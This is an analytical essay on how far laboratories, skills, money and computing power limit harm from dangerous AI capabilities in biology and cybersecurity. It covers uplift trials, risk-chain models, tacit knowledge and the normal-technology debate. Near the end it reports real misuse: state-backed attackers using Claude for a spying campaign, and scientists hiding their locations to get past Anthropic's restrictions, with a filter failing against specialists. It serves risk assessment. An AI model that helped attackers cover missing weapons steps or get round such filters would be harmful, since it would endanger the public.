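# How Far Harm from Dangerous AI Capabilities Depends on Laboratories, Tools, Money and Computing Power

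## How capability, complements and harm fit together

Companies that develop large AI models, and the government institutes that work with them, test new models for knowledge and skills that someone could use to cause serious harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security. The results matter because several companies have promised extra safeguards once a model passes a set level. However, a test score describes only the model, and a person also needs intent, skill, a workplace, materials, software and money to cause harm. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task with little human direction, faces similar requirements, since it needs computers to run on and some way to pay for what it uses. Researchers disagree about how much these requirements limit harm, how fast they are weakening, and whether tests of models should take them into account.

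A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. In other kinds, specialists try to get harmful help from a model, or researchers give people a task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly treats scores as proxies for hazard that often don't reflect how attackers behave or where people use the model.

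*Uplift* is how much better people do with a model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. A model that repeats what a search engine already finds gives little uplift, however alarming its text looks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. It also proposes that researchers fix in advance the conditions that could change the result, such as how well participants know the model, what tools are used with it, and whether participants can come back and try again.

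A *threat model* describes who might do harm, with what resources, and by what steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds each threat model from an actor, a target and a type of attack. For computer attacks, standard lists of the three yield 560 combinations, which the team narrows down by considering what has happened before and what is plausible. A hobbyist and a state agency may get the same answers from the same AI model but have very different means of acting on them, and the threat model records that difference.

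### What a task needs besides the model

A *complement* is something outside the model that a task also needs. The idea comes from the economics of innovation. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) explained why firms that invent something often see others make the money. He argued that where imitation is easy, the profits may go to whoever owns certain "complementary assets". His main example is the British firm EMI, where an engineer developed the CAT scanner. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In a later version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece wrote that know-how almost always has to be combined with other things, such as competitive manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support.

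Teece's idea applies only loosely here. He studied who profits from an invention, whereas the question here is whether anyone can do damage with a capability. His claim that know-how achieves little until someone combines it with other assets still holds. Ownership matters less, because a firm may need secure control of a factory for decades, while an attacker may need a piece of equipment for a month and could rent it, borrow it or pay someone else to do the work.

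The complements at issue are these:

- skill, including the practical kind that people learn from each other;
- a wet lab, where people do physical biological or chemical work, and the materials for it;
- software tools, which turn a model's text into action on a computer;
- a means of payment and an identity that suppliers will accept;
- computing power, to run a model or to train one;
- organisation, or the ability to keep several people working on one thing for long enough, and quietly enough, to finish it.

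No task needs all of these complements equally. For example, breaking into a computer network does not require a laboratory, and a lone attacker has little to organise.

Teece also sorted complementary assets by how closely they fit the innovation. Generic assets, such as the factory equipment used to make running shoes, serve many purposes. An asset is specialised if it depends on the innovation or the innovation depends on it, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed the engine. Teece wrote that generic equipment and skills are nearly always available within an industry. By that reasoning, needing a laptop or a general-purpose cloud account should slow an attacker less than needing a facility equipped for one unusual process. Generic goods are also harder to police, because almost everyone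 who buys them has an ordinary use for them.

A complement protects against harm only as long as nothing can replace it. A *substitute* is something that can replace another input, as when a robot or a model's advice replaces a trained person. Arguments about complements often turn out to be about substitutes. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, quotes the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker under the heading of a "myth". Tucker expected commercial kits and wider training to bring advanced biological techniques within the reach of amateurs. He did not deny that skill was scarce, but he thought that kits would make up for the shortage.

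### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Skill is the complement that a chatbot seems most able to replace, and much of the dispute concerns the part of it called *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. Teece argued that written knowledge is easy to pass on, while tacit knowledge is hard to pass on unless those who have it can demonstrate it. In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy likened laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned almost by apprenticeship, and said that having the recipe does not mean you can bake the soufflé.

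The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which Endy's soufflé can illustrate. Relational knowledge could be written down but stays unwritten for social reasons, such as secrecy or an expert's failure to notice that a beginner lacks it. One example is a good cook's knowledge of how egg whites look just before they are overbeaten. Bodily knowledge, such as how to fold the mixture without flattening it, comes through repetition, so a beginner would need practice even with a perfect description. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, such as a restaurant kitchen whose members know without asking who does what and when. A new cook learns it by working there, and much of it is lost when the team breaks up.

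The division matters because a language model should help more with some kinds of tacit knowledge than with others. It should help most with unwritten judgement, because it can answer questions and comment on a photograph of a failed attempt. It should help less with bodily skill, though good feedback might shorten the practice needed. Its effect on collective knowledge is harder to predict, because a model might help a group coordinate or might let one person work without the group. So knowing that a task requires tacit knowledge is not enough to tell how much an AI model could help with it.

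### Multiplying the steps

To see how capability and complements combine, treat a harmful task as a chain in which every link has to hold. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, set out a simple version for biological risk. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on success at another, then the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances at each step:

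P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The expected number of harmful events is P times the number of attempts.

Suppose a task has three steps, with chances of success of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the whole task succeeds 1% of the time. An AI model that only raises the first step's chance from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the total to 5%. If the last step were much harder, with a chance of 0.01, the same help would raise the total from 0.05% to 0.25%.

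| Case | First step | Second step | Last step | Whole task | Expected successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier last step, no AI model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% | 1 |
| Easier last step, with AI model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 5 |
| Harder last step, no AI model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Harder last step, with AI model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.25 |

The uplift ratio is five in both cases, but the absolute gain is 4 percentage points in one and 0.2 in the other. The ratio stays the same because the chances of success on the unchanged steps appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out. A researcher could therefore measure the ratio on the first step alone, without knowing anything about the rest of the task. Calculating the absolute gain also requires the chances of success on the other steps, which depend on the complements. Vaccaro and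 colleagues give a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety researcher. Whether it should depends on the last column of the table and on how much harm one success would do.

A *bottleneck* is the step that most limits whether the whole task succeeds. In a chain of independent steps, it is the one with the lowest chance of success, because making that step certain raises the total chance most. In the example with the harder last step, making that step certain would multiply the total by 100, compared with 10 for the first step and 2 for the second. Other researchers define bottlenecks by the resources they take. Murray and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted computer attacks that counted any step taking at least a tenth of the attacker's estimated resources as a bottleneck, so one attack can have several.

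A single step at zero blocks the whole chain. When people without the model cannot do a task at all, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. But if that task is one step of several and a later step is also at zero, the chance of harm is still zero. True zeros are rare, however, and an analyst can enter one by mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that a formula in which any missing factor cancels the risk needs a separate justification for each pathway. Their example is an AI system without direct access to outside tools, which can still affect the world through people who act on its output.

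Sandberg and Nelson used the chain to ask who would most likely be behind a biological attack. They assumed a great many weak actors and very few powerful ones. They modeled the chance of success at each step as an S-shaped curve, so actors well below the required level nearly always fail, actors well above it nearly always succeed, and the chance rises steeply in between. The most likely culprit was a powerful actor, even though weak actors were far more numerous. With fewer steps in the chain, weak actors quickly became the more likely culprits.

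A service or machine that removes steps from a task can change which people a government should worry about, as well as how much it should worry. In an invented example, one strong actor has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step, and a hundred weak actors each have a 0.3 chance. If the task has six steps, the strong actor succeeds 53% of the time, and the weak actors together average 0.07 successes. If it has two steps, the strong actor succeeds 81% of the time, and the weak actors together average nine successes.

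Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a chain of this kind to an epidemic started on purpose by one person or a very small group. His six quantities are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could do the laboratory part, the share whom defences would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. He then supposed a future AI system that could coach people in both laboratory work and planning, with no new safeguards. This changes only the share who could do the laboratory part and the share who would try, raising both. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Eleven outside reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave medians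 of 0.1% and 0.6% for the same two cases. Righetti's 90% range for the case with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than eightyfold spread, so the uncertainty about the rest of the chain is larger than the sevenfold effect of the AI system.

Murray and colleagues define risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, times the harm when it does. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separates three effects: a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach bigger or better-defended victims. A trial that counts how many participants finish a task measures only the first effect.

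### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose a thousand people face three steps, and a tenth of them could pass each one. If passing one step doesn't affect the chance of passing another, about one person would pass all three. If the same hundred people pass every step, because all three require the same training, a hundred would. Multiplying the probabilities still works if each is the chance of passing a step given that the earlier steps were passed, and Murray and colleagues ask their experts for estimates of that kind. They concede that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try. If a rise in the chance of success from 1% to 5% also doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold instead of fivefold.

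AI models add another source of correlation between the steps of an attack, since a model that is good at one step is probably good at others. Jackson and colleagues call the usual assumption of independence "rarely justified". In the worked example, a model that also doubled the probability of the last step from 0.2 to 0.4 would bring the total to 10%. Accounting for these correlations takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs to consider grows much faster than the number of steps. Five quantities make 10 pairs, and ten make 45.

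A substitute provides another way to complete a step. If the alternatives are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail. In the harder case, where the last step has a 0.01 chance of success, suppose that a commercial service offers another way to do that step with a chance of 0.2. The chance of completing the step rises to about 0.21, and the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.05% to about 1%. This is a twentyfold increase with no AI model involved, compared with the fivefold increase from the AI model's help with the first step. When a complement is the bottleneck, a new substitute for it can raise the chance of success more than a better model would.

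Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 1% chance at the whole task who starts from scratch ten times has almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If they can instead try each step up to ten times before moving on, the original chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 rise to 0.65, 0.999 and 0.89, and the chance of completing the whole task rises to 58%. These figures assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. Someone who fails because they lack a piece of knowledge will keep failing until they find it, and someone who learns from every failure will do better than these figures suggest. Repetition also uses up materials, money and time, so complements limit the number of tries.

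Defenders also change their measures, and attackers watch them and adapt. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) objected to treating threat, vulnerability and consequence as separate terms, because an intelligent adversary goes where defences are weak and the damage would be great. Strengthening one target therefore changes the likelihood of attack on the others. An analysis in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) had already found that branching diagrams of probabilities were not enough on their own to model terrorism. Jackson and colleagues find the same weakness in most current work on AI risk, which sets one likely attack against one fixed defence. A static chain can therefore overstate the value of a safeguard that attackers can avoid, or understate the value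 of one that limits their attempts. If detection held the persistent attacker in the last example to two tries at each step, the chance of success would fall from 58% to about 5%.

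## The view that limits outside the model hold harm back

Some researchers hold that an AI model makes only a few steps of a harmful task easier, and that the other steps stay hard for reasons that have little to do with the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, state this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a "normal" technology, meaning that it will probably change society as those did, over decades and through changes in how people and organisations work, and that people can stay in control of it.

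### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion is the social process by which use of those products spreads. It can require firms, habits and laws to change, which is why electric power took decades to make factories more productive. Each stage has its own speed limits. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. The tool relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that was in the old records but would come too late to be useful with a new patient.

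On this view, benchmarks measure little besides progress in methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this poor evidence that it could practise law, because the exam depends more on memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, than on skills that are hard to test. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble real professional work.

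Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the next step, in which a capable system gains enough autonomy and resources to do great damage.

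A later explanation, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), states the core of the thesis: "There is a long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact." It adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be)" external to the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The words "and should be" make the thesis partly a recommendation. Some limits last only as long as a hospital or supplier insists on them.

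### Why they do not call a model safe or dangerous in itself

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or file. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline at work, and the harmful part is the link or file, which is not shown to the model. A model that refused to write any phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model that was certain never to help one would have to turn away everyone who works in bioengineering. They compared the search for a model nobody can misuse to an attempt to build a computer that is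 of no use to criminals. The exceptions are outputs that are objectionable however they are used, such as sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted text.

They think the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is always yes, so they want testers to find out what attackers can newly do and warn the people who have to defend against it. They approved of how OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. But an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and equipment, and the study left open whether AI could help anyone get them.

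*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with much of this but objected to any blanket rule. It argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where the model is used. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that testing models and training them to refuse are not useless.

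Their argument is stronger for intent than for capability. A single request often contains too little information to identify what the user is planning. But a tester can show that a new model makes one step much easier for almost anyone who tries it. How much that matters depends on the other steps, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

### Attackers do not have to wait for diffusion

Slow diffusion would be a weak defence against misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on it. In their second essay with the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can rely on a new system, but a criminal can start using it immediately. Their argument about misuse therefore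 rests on the balance between attack and defence (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on resilience (society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it).

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. They admit that attackers briefly had the upper hand in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

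They have become more guarded on this subject. In 2025 they wrote that advances in automated flaw-finding tend to favour defenders. A year later they wrote that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two events that happened in between. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that attackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. In April 2026 it revealed that another of its models, Mythos, had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and it withheld the model from general release. The spying campaign is weaker evidence about lone attackers because it had a state's support.

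In biology, the second Knight essay stays closer to the original claim. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI may make some information easier to get, but argue that an attack still depends on materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how. Governments can tighten control over those now without restricting AI, and the controls would work just as well against attackers who don't use AI.

In biology, this view relies on physical and human requirements that a model cannot meet, and on better defences. In computer security, it relies almost entirely on defenders using the same models faster than attackers do, which may or may not happen, depending on money and organisation.

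### Know-how and the joining of stages

Scholars of past weapons programmes have reached a similar position on biology. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) criticises a prediction that she traces back to the 1980s. Analysts have warned with each new technology, from synthetic biology and gene editing to AI, that amateurs would soon be able to do what once required experts. She argues that access to technology was seldom the main obstacle for either states or smaller groups.

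She starts from the premise that written instructions leave out much of what their writers know and are suited to the laboratory where they were developed. Water, equipment and staff differ between laboratories, so anyone who follows a protocol elsewhere has to adapt it. She cites a Soviet weapon that took five years to reproduce at a second site, although the staff there had full protocols and eventually worked alongside the weapon's designers.

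One objection is that a chatbot, unlike a printed protocol, can answer questions when something goes wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two responses. First, AI-generated advice can contain serious errors that a person without training can't recognise. Second, even perfect advice would be explicit knowledge, which doesn't give anyone the skill to carry it out or adjust it to local conditions. The first response becomes weaker as models make fewer mistakes, but the second does not. Only evidence about what beginners manage to do in the laboratory can show how much the second matters.

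She also thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that someone could write down. Like Collins, she includes knowledge that belongs to a team and personal skill, which one person can pick up from another by working alongside them, without either noticing. She adds knowledge held in an organisation's habits and in the way it structures work. No individual has all of these kinds of knowledge. A secret programme is badly placed to build them, because it usually starts with little expertise and its secrecy hinders learning.

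Her last objection is that most assessments ask only whether AI could help someone design or obtain a biological agent. Turning an agent into a weapon means carrying it through further stages, each of which requires different skills and gives the material another chance to spoil. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times met contamination problems that they could not overcome.

This history is the best available evidence on how such projects fail, but it applies to some threat models better than others. States wanted weapons that worked reliably and in quantity. A small group with lower standards might not need everything a state programme did, and no past programme had an adviser that could answer questions at any hour. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that researchers observe working scientists who use AI and record where it helps them and where they get stuck, which would help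 supply the missing evidence about such advisers.

### An early review of the evidence

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Kapoor, examined how much research then supported the fear that AI would make biological attacks easier. They found four studies of whether language models help people find information and plan. In the earliest, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. No comparison group used only the internet, so the study could not show uplift. The research organisation RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI found no significant uplift among 100 participants, half of them with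 doctorates in biology. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not give full details.

The results are less reassuring than they look. A non-significant result from 45 people can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. According to one table caption in the review, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but Anthropic had not said whether its result was significant. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

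Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical work linking better access to information with success at any later step. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that a biological attack would require. They thought that specialised AI tools for biology would mainly help people who were already expert, since using them well takes training, money and laboratory work. They concluded that biological harm from AI remained "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but warned against reading this as a dismissal. They called for analysis of the whole chain, from the first idea to the release of an agent.

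Some of that work now exists. Righetti's six-part estimate and the risk models of Murray and colleagues both appeared in 2025, and researchers have since tested beginners in a working laboratory. But Peppin and colleagues' verdict on current models is out of date, because the newest system they discussed was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. OpenAI was already using the argument from complements to decide how dangerous o1 was. It judged that the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

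### Risks that nobody foresees

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of the normal-technology thesis but disagrees with it about safety. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, and noted that economic growth was average and that employment was still rising among radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that every general-purpose technology creates risks that past experience does not predict, and that AI is especially abnormal because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

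As Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out, one can consistently accept their economic arguments without their safety arguments, or the reverse, because the two overlap little. Their answer to Thompson, which takes up most of the second Knight essay, concerns the drawbacks of such rules. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They think such measures need a stronger justification but do not rule them out.

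Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a ban would work. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but governments could enforce them to some degree because the weapons need enriched uranium, and AI has no equivalent material. The basic methods of AI are widely known, and openly released models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. To gain more than those months, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and one discovery that made training cheaper could undo the effort. They do think a short delay could be useful, because testing models before release, if governments and companies do it well, could give defenders time to prepare.

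This answer is stronger on cost than on foresight. Resilience suits an unpredictable technology because nobody has to guess which model will cause trouble. But the measures Kapoor and Narayanan propose for biology, such as checking orders and tracking dangerous materials, guard against known routes to harm. Early-warning systems and agencies that can act together would do more against a surprise. Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about that kind of preparation, at least in the United States, where they think accumulated veto points and procedure have weakened the government's ability to act. If the government fails to invest in resilience, they expect it will eventually be forced to take the extraordinary measures they oppose.

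Thompson also raises the possibility of AI systems that build better AI systems, each generation speeding up the next. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design does not remove a bottleneck outside the system, but they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement arrives. In a July conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework on the condition that such self-improvement does not arrive. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what happens in society.

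## The view that these limits are weak and getting weaker

In biology, the argument that limits outside the model hold back harm relies heavily on the difficulty of learning the necessary skills. Opponents reply that analysts exaggerate this difficulty and that models can now supply much of what a learner lacks. They also point out that the people best placed to exploit a model already have laboratories. Some also doubt that the physical limits will last. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, said it was unclear how long equipment and materials would stay scarce, given laboratory automation, outsourcing and the spread of amateur laboratories. It added that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome such shortages.

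### A self-taught attacker

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments may create a false sense of security because they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. OpenAI had relied on that barrier in its reasoning about its o1 model.

Brent and McKelvey begin their argument with a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb and used it in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, taught himself largely from the internet, and worked alone from first idea to attack. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that he had to follow instructions but also repeatedly choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems. Beginners supposedly cannot acquire that sort of judgement without an apprenticeship. According to the commentary, Brent and McKelvey consider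 his work more complex than the laboratory operations required for research on animal viruses.

They draw up a list of "elements of success" that someone could put into words, based on this case and on earlier efforts to document laboratory procedures. They then tested, through conversations, whether three AI models from 2024 could supply those elements for one case, producing a virus. They report that the guidance was accurate and conclude that models can already guide a motivated user.

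One success refutes the claim that nobody can do complex technical work without a teacher, but it doesn't show how often people succeed, because those who try and give up leave fewer records. Because the bomber had no AI model, his case shows what a determined person can do with the internet alone, which is the baseline for measuring uplift. If that baseline is higher than analysts thought, the danger is also greater, but AI's share of it may not be. The conversations are evidence about AI, but only about the accuracy of its text, and a beginner would still have to carry out the instructions.

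Success with explosives may not carry over to living things either. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay from the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera points out that a trace of contamination a chemist could ignore can ruin a biological culture, because the contaminant multiplies. One reader with laboratory experience replied that she had exaggerated, and that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for most of the handling she describes.

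### Skills that take weeks and judgement that takes years

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak are scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks and tests AI models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), they and four colleagues wrote that the term “tacit knowledge” groups together abilities of very different difficulty. They describe three kinds of tacit knowledge much like Collins's, but think the division is of limited use for judging risk, because people can acquire some bodily skills quickly, while some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome. They therefore rank skills by how long they take to learn.

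| Skill | SecureBio's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

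Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but they object to treating the upper rows as part of it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students, some still at school, enter the iGEM competition in biological engineering each year. Amateurs work in community laboratories or build their own. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

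Going by these numbers, basic laboratory competence is common. But most of those students learned in a stocked laboratory with a teacher nearby, and a degree is not evidence that its holder could complete a long project alone. The 30,000 capable people in the estimates Peppin and colleagues cited are equal to less than a quarter of the number of American graduates in that one year.

Much depends on another of SecureBio's claims, that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. The head count is not evidence for or against it. SecureBio and its critics roughly agree on how long the harder skills take to learn. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet case, staff at the second site needed three more years to adapt the procedure after the weapon's designers had come to help, which fits the fourth row of the table. SecureBio and its critics disagree about whether an attacker needs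 those skills.

If people can learn the basics in weeks from free materials, a model adds little to that part of the task. It would help most with problems the documents don't cover, and models have become much better at those. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, participants see descriptions of experiments that have gone wrong, often with a photograph, and have to explain what happened. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, described the results in an interview recorded in January 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions from their own specialities and teams of experts about 40%, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the leading models score about 52%.

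Moulange thinks these scores refute the claim that tacit knowledge would always be a barrier. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested an explanation for the scores to Transformer, an AI policy publication. He said people may call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind, while a model can hold them without that experience.

Together, the table and the test support the strongest version of this view, which is that a beginner could acquire the manual skills through practice and get the judgement from a model. Its weak point is that the beginner would have to notice the details that matter and report them to the model, whereas a test question already contains them. Moulange concedes that the test does not cover physical skills. In mid-2025, when models were already beating experts on such questions, a trial with 153 beginners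 found no significant effect of model access on how many completed its core laboratory tasks.

### Help for people who already have a laboratory

A trial of beginners may test the wrong people. In an earlier version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025), Brent and McKelvey criticized benchmarks for overlooking the help AI gives to people who are already skilled. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* in early 2026 were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

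A trained person knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They may also have a laboratory, colleagues and accounts with suppliers, and lack only one piece of knowledge. A model that provides it can give them the last thing they need, while a beginner with the same help would still have every other step to complete. Experts should therefore benefit from a new model before beginners do, and a company that waits for beginners to succeed in trials would learn of the danger late.

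The obvious objection is that beginners far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt an attack, regardless of training, in a country with 250 million untrained adults and 250,000 trained biologists. On average, there would be 250 untrained attackers and 0.25 trained ones. Suppose also that an untrained person has a 0.1 chance of success at every step, that a trained person has a 0.9 chance at every step except one, where the chance is also 0.1, and that a model raises the chance at that step to 0.5 for both.

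| Task and attacker | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Expected extra successes if each attacker tries once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, trained | 8.1% | 40.5% | 0.08 |
| Three steps, untrained | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 |
| Six steps, trained | 5.9% | 29.5% | 0.06 |
| Six steps, untrained | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.001 |

The model adds more risk through beginners in the short task, but in the long task it adds about sixty times more through trained people than through beginners. The long-task result agrees with what Sandberg and Nelson found about powerful actors. So the case for watching experts first is strongest if the critics are right that the chain of steps is long. If SecureBio is right that a simple path exists, beginners matter more. In either case, a trial with 153 participants could not detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%.

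There is little evidence about experts. A researcher who helped run the beginners' trial described its lessons in a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He wrote that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, and that researchers should start piloting studies of experts now because these will be much harder to run. Teams of experts are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and work with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, only Anthropic currently runs trials of expert uplift, and outsiders cannot replicate them.

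### Suspected misuse by working scientists

Some evidence about skilled users comes from the records of Anthropic, an AI company. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. All the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they concealed their locations. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It described the users as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

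None of the five cases in the report resembles the untrained person working alone who is studied in most uplift trials. One project was to take place at a military research institute. In another, the data suggested that the research group probably had physical access to the organisms it was studying. A third user was applying for a grant for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, and the last two cases involved state-supported research programmes.

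How much Claude helped is less clear. In the second case, Anthropic's safeguards confined the researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical. In the third, a newer model drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. In the last two, Anthropic's filter largely failed to impede the work, because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were specialists working on new compounds. That supports the complaint that focusing on novices leaves a gap. But the scientists already had institutional backing, and nobody knows how far they would have got without Claude.

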